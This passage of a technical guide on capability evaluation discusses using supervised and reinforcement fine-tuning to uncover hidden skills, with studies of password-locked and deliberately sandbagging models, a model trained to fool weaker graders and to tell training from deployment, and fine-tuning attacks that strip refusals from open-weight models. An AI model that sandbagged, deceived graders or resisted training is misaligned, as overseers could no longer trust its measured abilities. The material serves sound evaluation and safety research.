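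According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model could lower its performance on dangerous-capability tests on instruction or by its own choice. A developer therefore has to argue that a leading model does not sandbag selectively, since it can no longer argue that the model is unable to. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and where it falls short, the developer has to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself.

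## Choosing what to fine-tune on: demonstrations, rewards or both

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a dangerous capability can train it to imitate good answers, reward it for good answers of its own, or do one after the other. The choice affects what a low test score after training means, because training on poor answers, or with a reward the model never receives, can fail to bring out a skill the model already has.

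### How training can bring out a skill

Suppose a model could write a correct program but, given the evaluator's prompt, writes a faulty one. For SFT, the evaluator supplies a problem $x$ and a good answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The software works out how likely the model was to write each token after the ones before it, and shifts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

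where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. The loss is small if the model would probably have written that answer itself. A model that already knows how to program can lower the loss on most of the tokens at once by answering competently, which should take a much smaller change than learning to program.

Long answers are especially useful for this. If each of 200 tokens is 10% more likely when the model answers competently, the whole answer is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times more likely. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so each example provides much less training signal.

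In RL, there is no answer to copy. The model makes $N$ attempts $a_1, \dots, a_N$ at the problem, a grader gives each a reward $r_j$ (say, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong), and the software shifts the weights in the direction

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} (r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_j \mid x).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, and $\nabla \log \pi(a_j \mid x)$ is the direction that makes attempt $a_j$ more likely. This is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that also rescales the result. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a weight of $+7/8$ and each of the others gets $-1/8$. Correct answers become a little more common, so the next round contains more of them to reinforce. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every term is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

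The result of SFT depends on what the demonstrations contain. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that if they contain no example of a behaviour, the loss doesn't push the model to discover it. The paper calls any comparison between SFT and RL ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from. An upper bound based on SFT needs the same detail, since a model that didn't improve when trained on a beginner's answers might have improved when trained on an expert's.

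### The password-locked experiments

To measure how much of a hidden skill training recovers, an evaluator needs a model that certainly has one. Researchers know of few natural cases, so Greenblatt and colleagues built their own. They trained open models of about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers, usually those of a good version of the same model, when the prompt began and ended with a password. When the password was missing or wrong, the models learned to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters.

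They then tried to recover the skill by training without the password. They used the score with the password as the ceiling, which let them measure the shortfall $g$ that a real evaluator cannot see. They split each problem set into separate parts for training the weak model, locking the strong one, eliciting the skill and measuring the result. They ran the experiments with three seeds and reported the standard error across them.

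| Task | Problems | Good demonstrations | Result of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837, all solvable by GPT-4 | GPT-4's programs | Close to the ceiling with very few |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 12,500 | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the ceiling with very few |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | Reference explanations from GPT-4 | Most of the gain with very few, but a large gap remained |
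| MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 15,439 | The correct answers | Most of the performance with a few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and using 512 was not much better than using four. Eight examples recovered most of the performance on MATH, which Krasheninnikov (2024) called "insanely high sample efficiency" in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the experiments. These results slightly overstate the method's performance, because the team chose the number of epochs for each condition by its average test score over the same three seeds.

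The demonstrations did not have to cover the whole task either. Training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the other branches, even when each had its own password. Recovery across MMLU subjects was also usually good but varied more. This could help an evaluator who can get expert answers for only part of a dangerous field, provided the hidden skill behaves like one skill throughout the field.

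### Demonstrations that fall short of the model

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, which is weaker than the locked models are with the password. The trained models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. This is because the loss penalises any departure from the demonstration, even one that would improve the answer. The trained models probably did better than Llama-7B only because some of its mistakes were hard to imitate.

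The score rises with the first few demonstrations and then levels off. An evaluator who did not know the model's actual limit could mistake this plateau for it. A few better demonstrations might correct the mistake, but more from the same source would not.

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 was better than the earlier version at these tasks, the training pulled it towards worse answers. Greenblatt and colleagues say their Llama-7B result weakens the conclusions such a test can support.

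Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full skill. On the task of explaining programming mistakes, SFT on good reference explanations left the model well below the ceiling. The hidden skill came from a strong model trained partly by scoring its own explanations, which had taken it beyond what imitating the references could achieve. When the team used the strong model's explanations as demonstrations instead, SFT came very close to the ceiling. An evaluator seldom has examples in the style that suits a model best, because the model would have to be showing the skill already. Clymer's worry about models that do better with inhuman strategies is a more general form of this problem.

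Some of the locks were fragile. In a sanity check, training on a few answers from the *weak* model slightly raised the locked model's score on two of the four tasks, though those answers should have taught it nothing useful. Greenblatt and colleagues judge that this effect accounts for only a small part of the gains from good demonstrations, but it still suggests that these hidden skills were unusually easy to bring out.

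### When no attempt succeeds

If nobody can write good answers but a program can recognise them, RL is the natural choice. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the locked model answered 640 problems, the software selected the 64 best answers, and the model trained on them. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the model gave two answers to each problem, and training made the better one more likely relative to the worse. The team could not get PPO, a standard RL algorithm, to work well.

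Expert iteration and repeated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance on writing programs and explaining mistakes. They did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was so bad at mathematics that the training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Krasheninnikov reports that training recovered the same mathematical skill fairly well when the locked model imitated a stronger model. The hidden skill was equally good in both cases, so the starting behaviour caused the poorer result.

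If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that 640 independent attempts contain no correct answer is

$$(1-0.001)^{640} \approx 0.53.$$

In just over half of such rounds, there is nothing to reinforce, and expert iteration fills its training set with 64 wrong answers picked at random. If one answer is correct, the other 63 are still wrong. Fifty rounds make 32,000 attempts and would produce about 32 correct answers at that rate, so the model has some chance of starting to improve. If the model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, there is about a 73% chance that all 32,000 attempts fail.

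GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it needs a success and a failure together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, give the chance that $N$ attempts at a problem with success rate $p$ contain both:

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N.$$

When a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, the eight attempts that many training runs use give a useful signal only 8% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes 229 attempts. When Li and colleagues trained a mathematics model with eight attempts per problem, the share of problems on which every attempt failed peaked near 95% early in training and was still around 20% late in training.

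Li and colleagues moved attempts from problems the model had nearly mastered to those it rarely solved, giving some of the hardest problems 93 attempts each. Average benchmark scores rose by 2 to 4 points with the same total computation, and they estimate that dividing attempts equally would have needed about twice as much to match this. These points are part of the $g$ that default settings can leave behind. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) is a newer method for correcting the same defect, so evaluators should not assume that their training software already corrects it.

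An evaluator should check the grader before concluding from a reward of zero that a model can't do a task, because a model that writes the correct answer in the wrong place can also score zero. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed RL runs, Verma (2026) recommends first checking the code that extracts the final answer, the reward for correct formatting, and whether rewards vary within each group of attempts.

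### A task that looked impossible

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) shows how misleading a failed RL run can be. Its experiment used a puzzle in which ten branches, each ten points long, extend from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a named branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never found a correct path in training, so it never earned a reward.

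Prakash and Buvanesh tried ordinary RL and three methods that might help when rewards are rare. One encourages varied answers, and the other two try to reward useful steps along the way. All four finished with a success rate of zero, even though the two that reward steps trained for about five times as long as the others. Those two failed for the same reason as ordinary RL. They judge a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely, so if no attempt ever succeeds, they rate every step as equally useless.

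They then replaced half of the training puzzles with easier ones, which had five branches of five points, and used ordinary RL again. A model trained on this mixture solved about 85% of the hard puzzles. Even a model trained only on the easier puzzles solved about 65% of the hard ones.

The result depended on the choice of easier puzzles. When these had two branches of five points each, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. It learned to look up the answer in the list of connections when the easier puzzles had five branches of two points each. In both cases, the model mastered the easy half of the training set but still failed the hard half. An evaluator who tried only one of these mixtures would have counted it as another failed method.

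The model scored zero with all four failed methods on a task it could learn, because each method needed an occasional success to learn from. A positive control would not necessarily have revealed this limitation. All four methods worked on a puzzle with three branches of three points, which the model could already solve about 20% of the time. A control for RL therefore has to start from a success rate about as low as the one on the task being tested.

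The experiment used one small model and an artificial puzzle, and the easier examples may have taught a skill that no prompt could have brought out. The result is most relevant to customers who can fine-tune a model and to people who have its weights. If a training run produces no correct attempts, they can conclude only that the model started with a very low success rate. A report should therefore include the number of correct attempts during training as well as the final score.

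Evaluators can also raise the success rate by giving the model part of a solution during training. *POPE* (2026) reports that another small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 32 attempts on more than half of a set of mathematics problems. The paper's method shows the model the opening of a correct solution and lets it attempt the rest, so that some attempts earn a reward. According to the paper, expert solutions can help in this way even when training the model to imitate them is ineffective. Evaluators have to keep the hints out of the held-out set, or the final score will include the help.

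### Demonstrations first, then rewards

If an RL run cannot get started, the usual remedy is to do SFT first. Even mediocre demonstrations can raise the success rate from almost nothing to a few per cent, and RL can then improve on the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training briefly on answers of intermediate quality often let RL reach high scores in fewer steps. They advise stopping SFT earlier than the score from SFT alone would suggest.

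*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL as common practice where a reliable reward is available, and calls SFT essential if the model is unfamiliar with the task or cannot produce enough good attempts. In one example from *ACLArena* (2026), which involved AI agents that search for information, RL produced the main gains when it followed SFT. Without prior SFT, RL lowered the share of validly formatted outputs, and more outputs were cut off. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which studied models that process images as well as text, found that prior SFT helped RL but made less difference to stronger models, which already succeed often enough to learn from their own attempts.

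But SFT does not always help. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which SFT impaired later RL and others in which RL alone beat several combinations of the two. Some apparent advantages of newer methods over SFT followed by RL came from bugs in the training software and disappeared once researchers fixed them. The survey also reports that the best model after SFT is not necessarily the best starting point for RL, which fits the advice to stop SFT early.

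A product team has to choose a recipe, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound can mostly avoid that choice by running RL from the original model, from an early stage of SFT and from a later one, and keeping the highest score. $C_S$ is a maximum over the permitted methods, so trying a recipe that turns out badly costs money but does not weaken the bound, while leaving out one that would have worked does weaken it.

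### Clymer's conditions for trusting fine-tuning

Clymer's case for fine-tuning requires that the model underperform on the training items as well as on the test, and that the training signal penalise this underperformance through a higher loss in SFT or a lower reward in RL. The training must also be effective enough to remove the underperformance, which depends partly on the length of the training run and the learning rate.

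He expects the last step to go well in many cases. If a model underperforms because of reasoning such as "I am being evaluated and should do badly", dropping that reasoning is a simple change, and a few examples may be enough to teach it. The results on password-locked models support this, at least for simple locks and good demonstrations.

The second condition is hard to meet once a model is better than the people or models that supervise it. If it can do better than its demonstrators, SFT penalises its best answers along with its deliberate mistakes, as happened with the Llama-7B demonstrations. If its answers are too good for its graders to judge, RL won't reliably favour an excellent answer over one that only looks excellent, and may teach the model to exploit the graders' errors.

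Clymer thinks this may become a serious problem only with highly superhuman models, because people can concentrate their effort. A person might spend a week preparing or checking something that an agent produces in five minutes. He makes an exception for tasks where models have an advantage, such as recognising the author of an anonymous account from their writing style. A model might be generally less capable than people and still be far better at that.

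A model may also become better than its demonstrators long before its work becomes too hard to grade. For example, automated tests can grade software that no demonstrator could have written. In such fields, an evaluator can start with imperfect demonstrations and rely on RL for further improvement. In fields where checking an answer takes an expert or a laboratory, an evaluator with poor demonstrations is likely to have unreliable grades too.

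### Training with weaker supervisors

Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in a contest between two teams, according to The Decoder's press account, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give plausible but deliberately wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its instructions called for it. The second team tried to recover the model's real ability on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems, using ten verified answers and two supervisors weaker than the model, GPT-4o-mini and the still weaker Llama 3.1-8B. The first team knew the second team's training method in advance and could prepare against it.

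| Training | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| SFT on answers from Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 40% |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL alone, graded by a weaker supervisor | Almost always failed; nearly all mathematics runs gained nothing |
| RL alone on the ten verified examples | Failed |
| SFT on a weaker supervisor's answers, then RL | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1-8B |

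RL alone failed for two reasons. With a weak supervisor as grader, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, so the reward rose while accuracy did not. On the ten verified examples the grading was reliable, but the model rarely produced a correct answer. SFT made correct answers common enough for RL to reinforce, even when the demonstrations came from a weak supervisor. The Decoder reports that SFT followed by RL also worked on a version of the model that had already learned to fool its grader.

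Fine-tuning on ten verified answers worked about as well as fine-tuning on many more answers from GPT-4o-mini, and on mathematics it worked far better than fine-tuning on answers from Llama 3.1-8B. An evaluator with limited expert time should therefore probably use it to get a few answers that are certainly right. This fits the results from password-locked models, where the quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number.

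Evaluators can also use the recovery rates to estimate how much to add to a score. If training recovers a share $\rho$ of a model's true performance, a measured score $B$ corresponds to a true score of $B/\rho$. At a recovery rate of 88%, a measured score of 44% corresponds to a true score of 50%, so $g$ is 6 points. At a rate of 40%, the same true score would produce a measured score of 20%, so $g$ would be 30 points. Evaluators don't know the rate for a new model, and using one from an experiment assumes that the two models hide their skills in similar ways.

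### When the training items do not show the fault

Clymer's first condition can fail by accident. He imagines a developer that has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, which include collusion with other models. A model that holds back only on collusion would not hold back on the training tasks, so training on them would leave its behaviour on the test unchanged. With enough tasks, a random split would put similar ones in both the training and test sets, but developers seldom have enough.

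Including examples of every dangerous task in the training set makes the model less likely to underperform only on the test, but it may also teach the model the skills the developer meant to measure. Training on less similar tasks has the opposite effects. Clymer does not settle this trade-off, and the right balance depends on whose use of the model the bound covers.

Training may also fail to correct rare underperformance. If a model holds back on one training task in 1,000, correcting this would raise its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and an evaluator would not notice the difference. This is harmless if the risk depends on average performance, but not if a single success on the right task would be enough to cause harm.

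Ryd and colleagues also tested models that could tell training from deployment. With Llama 3.1-8B as supervisor, the share of performance recovered by SFT and then RL fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics, according to The Decoder, and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, SFT reduced the underperformance, then RL partly restored it. The models were answering correctly during training, so there was little left to correct.

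According to the press account, training and deployment have to look the same to the model, including the system settings and the format of the prompts. This is hard to achieve because current models often detect that they are being tested. An evaluator can at least compare the model's scores on the training items with its scores on similar items presented as ordinary use. If the model scores high on the training items from the start but low on the ordinary-use items, that would suggest that training and deployment look different to it. A capable model might also resist the training itself, so anyone who claims an upper bound has to state whether they assume that this did not happen.

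### How far built-in sandbagging resembles the real thing

All of these experiments used models that researchers had made to underperform, usually with a fairly short course of fine-tuning. Underperformance trained this way might be shallow and easy to undo with more fine-tuning. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with only 18 million parameters to apply chains of simple functions to four digits. They trained some models with the password behaviour from the beginning and added it to others afterwards. The models that had it from the beginning needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent.

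The models all unlocked eventually, and still needed only a few demonstrations. If eight examples can remove a lock added by fine-tuning, needing four times as many would mean 32, which most evaluators could collect. But a factor measured on a toy task with tiny models is weak evidence for any particular safety margin on a large model.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. A password is a simple trigger, whereas a real model's reasons for hiding a skill could depend on its situation in complicated ways. Their weak models first learned to imitate the strong ones, which gave RL more correct answers to reinforce than it might find in practice. They also trained most of the strong models specifically for the task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to bring out with further training. Finally, they did not model a developer who conceals a capability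 from auditors and takes steps to defeat fine-tuning.

All of these differences except the first clearly make the hidden skill easier to recover than a real one might be. Krasheninnikov said in 2024 that the results were a slight reason to worry less about sandbagging, especially where good demonstrations exist "but even in RL". The claim about demonstrations has held up well in the experiments with a much larger model, where ten verified answers recovered most of the performance. But RL alone failed almost completely in those experiments, which is a good reason to doubt the claim about RL.

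The later study has limits too. The Decoder notes that the study's tasks were short and single-step, while an agent working on software or research for hours has many more chances to do subtly worse than it could. The tests also did not distinguish honest failures from deliberate ones.

Clymer argues that stress tests on several kinds of underperforming model would largely answer the objection that the behaviour is artificial, particularly if all of them respond to training as the theory predicts. He thinks it is harder to get around the fact that such tests can only show whether training recovers performance up to a level somebody has already observed. Researchers can hide a model's ability to solve competition problems and check whether training restores it, because they have seen the model solve them, but they cannot run this check on an ability no one has seen the model use.

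## Setting the learning rate, epochs and data so that a failed run means something

Even with good demonstrations and a reliable grader, an evaluator may see no improvement because the training barely changed the model or damaged it. A training run is underpowered if it is too short, too badly tuned or too poorly supplied with data to reveal a capability the model has. The score from such a run is still a lower bound on what the model can do, but the lack of improvement isn't evidence for an upper bound.

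### How a setting can hide a skill

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company, calls the learning rate usually the most important setting in an experiment. Most fine-tuning software uses a version of Adam, an algorithm that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. Suppose an evaluator has 200 demonstrations, trains on 16 at a time and goes through them three times. That makes about 38 steps, so at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ no weight can move by much more than

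$$38 \times 10^{-5} \approx 0.0004.$$

If a model gets too little training to bring out a skill, it will score about the same as it did before training, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

Training for too long, or on data that are too narrow, can damage a model as badly as a learning rate that is too high. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well open-weight models keep their safeguards under further training. In the run that made Qwen3-8B most compliant with harmful requests, selected without regard to side effects, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on many subjects, fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state would fail a test of programming or laboratory planning whatever it could do before. A low score from a damaged model is therefore no evidence of a limit, although a high score is still evidence of ability.

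The number of epochs matters partly because it determines the number of steps, which is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step). Many runs raise the learning rate from zero to its peak during a warmup, then lower it back to zero along a cosine curve. In the last tenth of that decline, the rate is below 2.5% of its peak, so the score levels off whether or not the model has reached its limit. To find out whether it has, the evaluator has to run a longer schedule from the start.

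Too many epochs can cause overfitting, in which the model memorises the demonstrations instead of learning what they have in common. The training loss keeps falling while the score on new items drops. An evaluator who tests only the final model then misses the higher score it reached earlier in training. The evaluator can avoid this with little extra effort by saving checkpoints (copies of the weights) throughout the run and comparing them on the development set.

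The password-locked models needed only a few demonstrations, but more data can still raise a score. When Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 64 harmful examples, the best of 70 runs reached about 0.63 on StrongREJECT, which rates the usefulness of answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. With 3,000 examples, the best runs reached about 0.7 with a similar loss of general ability. Letting the search try other optimisers, the algorithms that compute the weight changes, did not improve the results.

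A wrong prompt template can also hide what a model has learned. Chat models are trained with particular markers around the user's message and their own reply, and a model trained with one layout may not show its new skill when tested with another. Hossain and colleagues treat the template as one more setting to search over. Automatic graders can also miss correct answers. One model in their tests scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, but 22% of its responses gave no answer letter, although the prompt asked for one. A grader that judged the answers by their meaning raised the score to 24%. The original grading had missed a quarter of the model's correct answers, though the model was still much weaker than the others.

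### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Evaluators often use LoRA because it needs less memory and compute than full fine-tuning, but to set an upper bound they need to know whether it elicits as much capability. The most thorough comparison, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium-sized sets of demonstrations, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. In RL on mathematics problems, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

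These results depend on the learning rate. Loss rises if the rate is too low or too high, and the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Searches on 14 models gave an average factor of 9.8. Thinking Machines warn that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA, which leaves them at about a tenth of the best value.

The factor may be larger for the short runs typical of elicitation. LoRA's update is the product of two matrices, one of which starts at zero, so changes to the other have almost no effect until the first has grown. Thinking Machines therefore suggest a factor of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps, though they call the evidence for that cut-off anecdotal.

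mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found the same tenfold gap on Qwen3-4B. But in Fireworks AI's *Three tests to run before you switch from LoRA to FullFT*, the best rates in one case were $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, a factor of 80. An evaluator should use the tenfold rule to choose where to begin the search and still try rates on both sides.

A LoRA rank that is too small limits how much the model can learn from fine-tuning. Thinking Machines cite research showing that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that text carries about 1 bit per token. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each unit of rank adds about 3 million trainable parameters, enough for about 6 million tokens. A set of 500 demonstrations of 500 tokens each contains only 250,000 tokens, so even rank 1 should be enough. Rank becomes a concern when the evaluator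 trains on a large body of technical text. If the rank is too small, the loss follows that of full fine-tuning for a while and then falls more slowly, without reaching a clear floor.

RL needs even less adapter capacity, since each attempt provides roughly one bit of information, namely whether it earned the reward. Making 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provides 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in the rank-1 adapter.

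The choice of layers and the batch size can also weaken a LoRA run. Many older recipes attach the small matrices only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Attaching them to the other main layers, the MLPs, worked much better, even with the same number of trained weights. Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance in some experiments, and raising the rank did not help.

Thinking Machines measured the supervised runs by their loss, which predicts test scores imperfectly. Fireworks AI point out that a model can reach almost zero training loss and still fail if one wrong decision spoils the whole answer. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so two models with equal loss may still behave differently on other tasks. Hossain and colleagues scored the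 models' answers in their searches and found similar averages, 0.82 for full fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 for LoRA. A well-tuned LoRA search is therefore a reasonable default. If the claim covers people who hold the weights, it is worth checking with at least one full fine-tuning run, because those people can do that too.

### Diagnosing a failed run

Most of these faults leave traces in the training log. The table lists the common ones, with the cheapest useful check for each.

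| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss does not fall | Learning rate too low, often one carried over from full fine-tuning to LoRA; a bug that leaves the weights frozen | Raise the rate tenfold; see whether the model can memorise ten examples |
| Training loss jumps or climbs | Learning rate too high; no warmup | Cut the rate to a third; add a warmup |
| Score still rising at the last checkpoint | Too few steps | Double the run, with a new schedule |
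| Best learning rate at the edge of the range tried | Range too narrow | Extend the range until the score falls on both sides of the best rate |
| Drop on unrelated tasks | Learning rate too high; too many steps; very narrow data | Score earlier checkpoints; lower the rate; mix in general data |
| Training loss falls but loss on new items rises | Overfitting | Use an earlier checkpoint; collect more varied data |
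| Training loss near zero but test score low | Overfitting; different templates in training and testing; data unlike the test; faulty grader | Read the answers; test the model on its own training items in the test format |
| LoRA keeps pace with full fine-tuning, then falls behind | Rank too small for the data | Raise the rate of trainable weights by raising the rank |
| LoRA learns slowly from the start | Small matrices on the attention layers only; batch too large | Attach them to all layers; reduce the batch |

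A clean log does not make a run adequate, since the loss can fall just as smoothly on weak demonstrations.

### Safeguards that survived only weak tests

Researchers have proposed many defences to make a model's refusals survive further training by strangers once its weights are public. They test a defence by training the defended model on harmful examples and checking whether it stays harmless. An evaluator who trains a model on a dangerous task and finds that it stays incapable is making the same kind of inference. Most of the defence studies measure whether a model will comply, which is probably easier to change than what it knows, so their numbers do not apply to tests of capability. But these studies are the best record of how often a failed training run misleads people.

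*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), repeating the attack with different random seeds overturned conclusions from the original evaluations, as did changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or data.

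*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, now includes a note confirming that the result after 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. TAR's developers also found that widely used training software had been replacing the user's seeds with a default one. This fault can make runs that were meant to use different data orders use the same one, so their agreement is very little evidence that the result holds across orders.

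RepNoise has shown the same instability since. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) attacked a model protected by RepNoise for 20 epochs with three seeds and got harmfulness scores of 16, 44 and 37. A rival defence scored between 25 and 27 each time. With only the first seed, RepNoise would have wrongly looked like the better defence, since it did worse than the rival on the other two.

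Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to each of four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained every defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run used LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps), and they tested the model at 21 checkpoints. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model with 0.528.

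The rise ranged from 0.02 to 0.52. One exception was Zephyr, one of the four models, which a defence called VAA kept below 0.07 at every checkpoint and learning rate. The defended model was also less capable before the attack, scoring 42.5% on a set of general questions against 66.4% for the undefended version. In other runs the model became more harmful but less capable. Qwen3 with VAA peaked at 0.36 and then fell back to 0.24, while its general score dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. An evaluator who tested only the last checkpoint would have recorded a harmfulness score a third below the peak.

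Each of the 72 runs used a single seed, and all used the same data. The highest learning rate was $10^{-4}$, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched up to $10^{-3}$, so a higher rate might have broken VAA on Zephyr. The result is strong evidence that resistance to a short attack does not imply resistance to a long one, and weaker evidence about any particular defence.

### Searching the settings systematically

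An evaluator who chooses settings by hand tends to stop at the first ones that seem to work. Hossain and colleagues ran an automatic search of 40 trials for almost every combination of model and attack. The search varied the learning rate (between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$), the number of steps (up to 1,024), the schedule, the template and, for LoRA, the rank. From each set of 40, they kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. All 21 models they tested, including five with published defences, exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack.

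Forty random trials have an 87% chance of finding at least one good setting if good settings make up 5% of the search space, and a 55% chance if they make up 2%. The search in *TAMPERBENCH* uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so it should do better than random choice, but it could still miss a skill that appears only under very particular settings.

The study also compared a weak attack with a strong one on the same defences. The weak attack had at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data were harmful. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. A researcher who ran only the weak test would have reported that Booster almost solved the problem.

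The 10% limit on lost ability suits a test of compliance, because a model that complies with every request but answers incompetently is of little use to an attacker. The limit is hard to apply precisely, because Hossain and colleagues measured general ability on only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about 2 points and the limit is a drop of 4.5 points, so chance will sometimes determine which runs qualify.

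A low harmfulness score can also come from low ability. After the attacks, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.84, although the two refused about equally often. The small model's answers were less specific and less convincing. As with refusals that look like inability, the evaluator has to read the answers to tell whether a low score reflects refusal or low ability.

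### Doubling the budget

Carlini and colleagues proposed a check in 2019 for attacks on image classifiers and similar systems. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, researchers should plot the attack's success against the number of iterations and verify that doubling the iterations does not increase it. Few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. To apply the same check to fine-tuning, the evaluator doubles the training steps, the data or the number of settings tried, and sees whether the best score changes.

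The lengths of past runs suggest that few researchers have pushed this far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the longest runs in ten earlier studies that tried to bring out knowledge of dangerous biology by fine-tuning. Four studies stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest run was 3,000 steps. Steps are only a rough measure because batch sizes differ. The 3,000-step study used one example per step, while a 500-step study used up to 128. A short run matters if the study reported that a safeguard held, but not if the attack succeeded. A review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

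O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach it back by training for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. The attempt largely failed. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a longer test was practical at this size. But the paper gives a single learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, for its two full fine-tuning runs and its two LoRA runs. If the best rates for the two methods were about ten times apart, as *LoRA Without Regret* found, at least one pair of runs was well away from its best rate. Doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes would not reveal this problem.

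The doubling test can also pass too early. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports five repeated attacks on TAR in which the loss stayed on a plateau for the first 500 steps, then began to vary widely between runs. An evaluator who doubled the number of steps from 250 to 500 would have seen no change and stopped.

Even a small gain from doubling can matter. Suppose each doubling adds $d$ points, and the people whom the claim covers could afford $k$ more doublings than the evaluator. If the trend continues, the evaluator needs

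$$B + kd \le U$$

to defend a ceiling of $U$. Take a best score of 30%, a ceiling of 40% and a gain of 2 points per doubling. Someone with 16 times the budget has four more doublings and would reach 38%. Someone with 100 times the budget has about 6.6 and would reach 43%, above the ceiling.

Measuring such a small $d$ is difficult. With 400 test items and a score near 30%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 3 points, so a measured gain of zero is compatible with a real gain of 6. Comparing budgets that differ by a factor of ten spreads the same error over 3.3 doublings and cuts the uncertainty to about 2 points per doubling. (Using the same items for both runs reduces it further.)

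An evaluator who has no more demonstrations to add can train the model on half of the existing ones and compare its score with the score from training on the full set. If the full set gives a higher score, more data would probably raise it again.

### Positive controls

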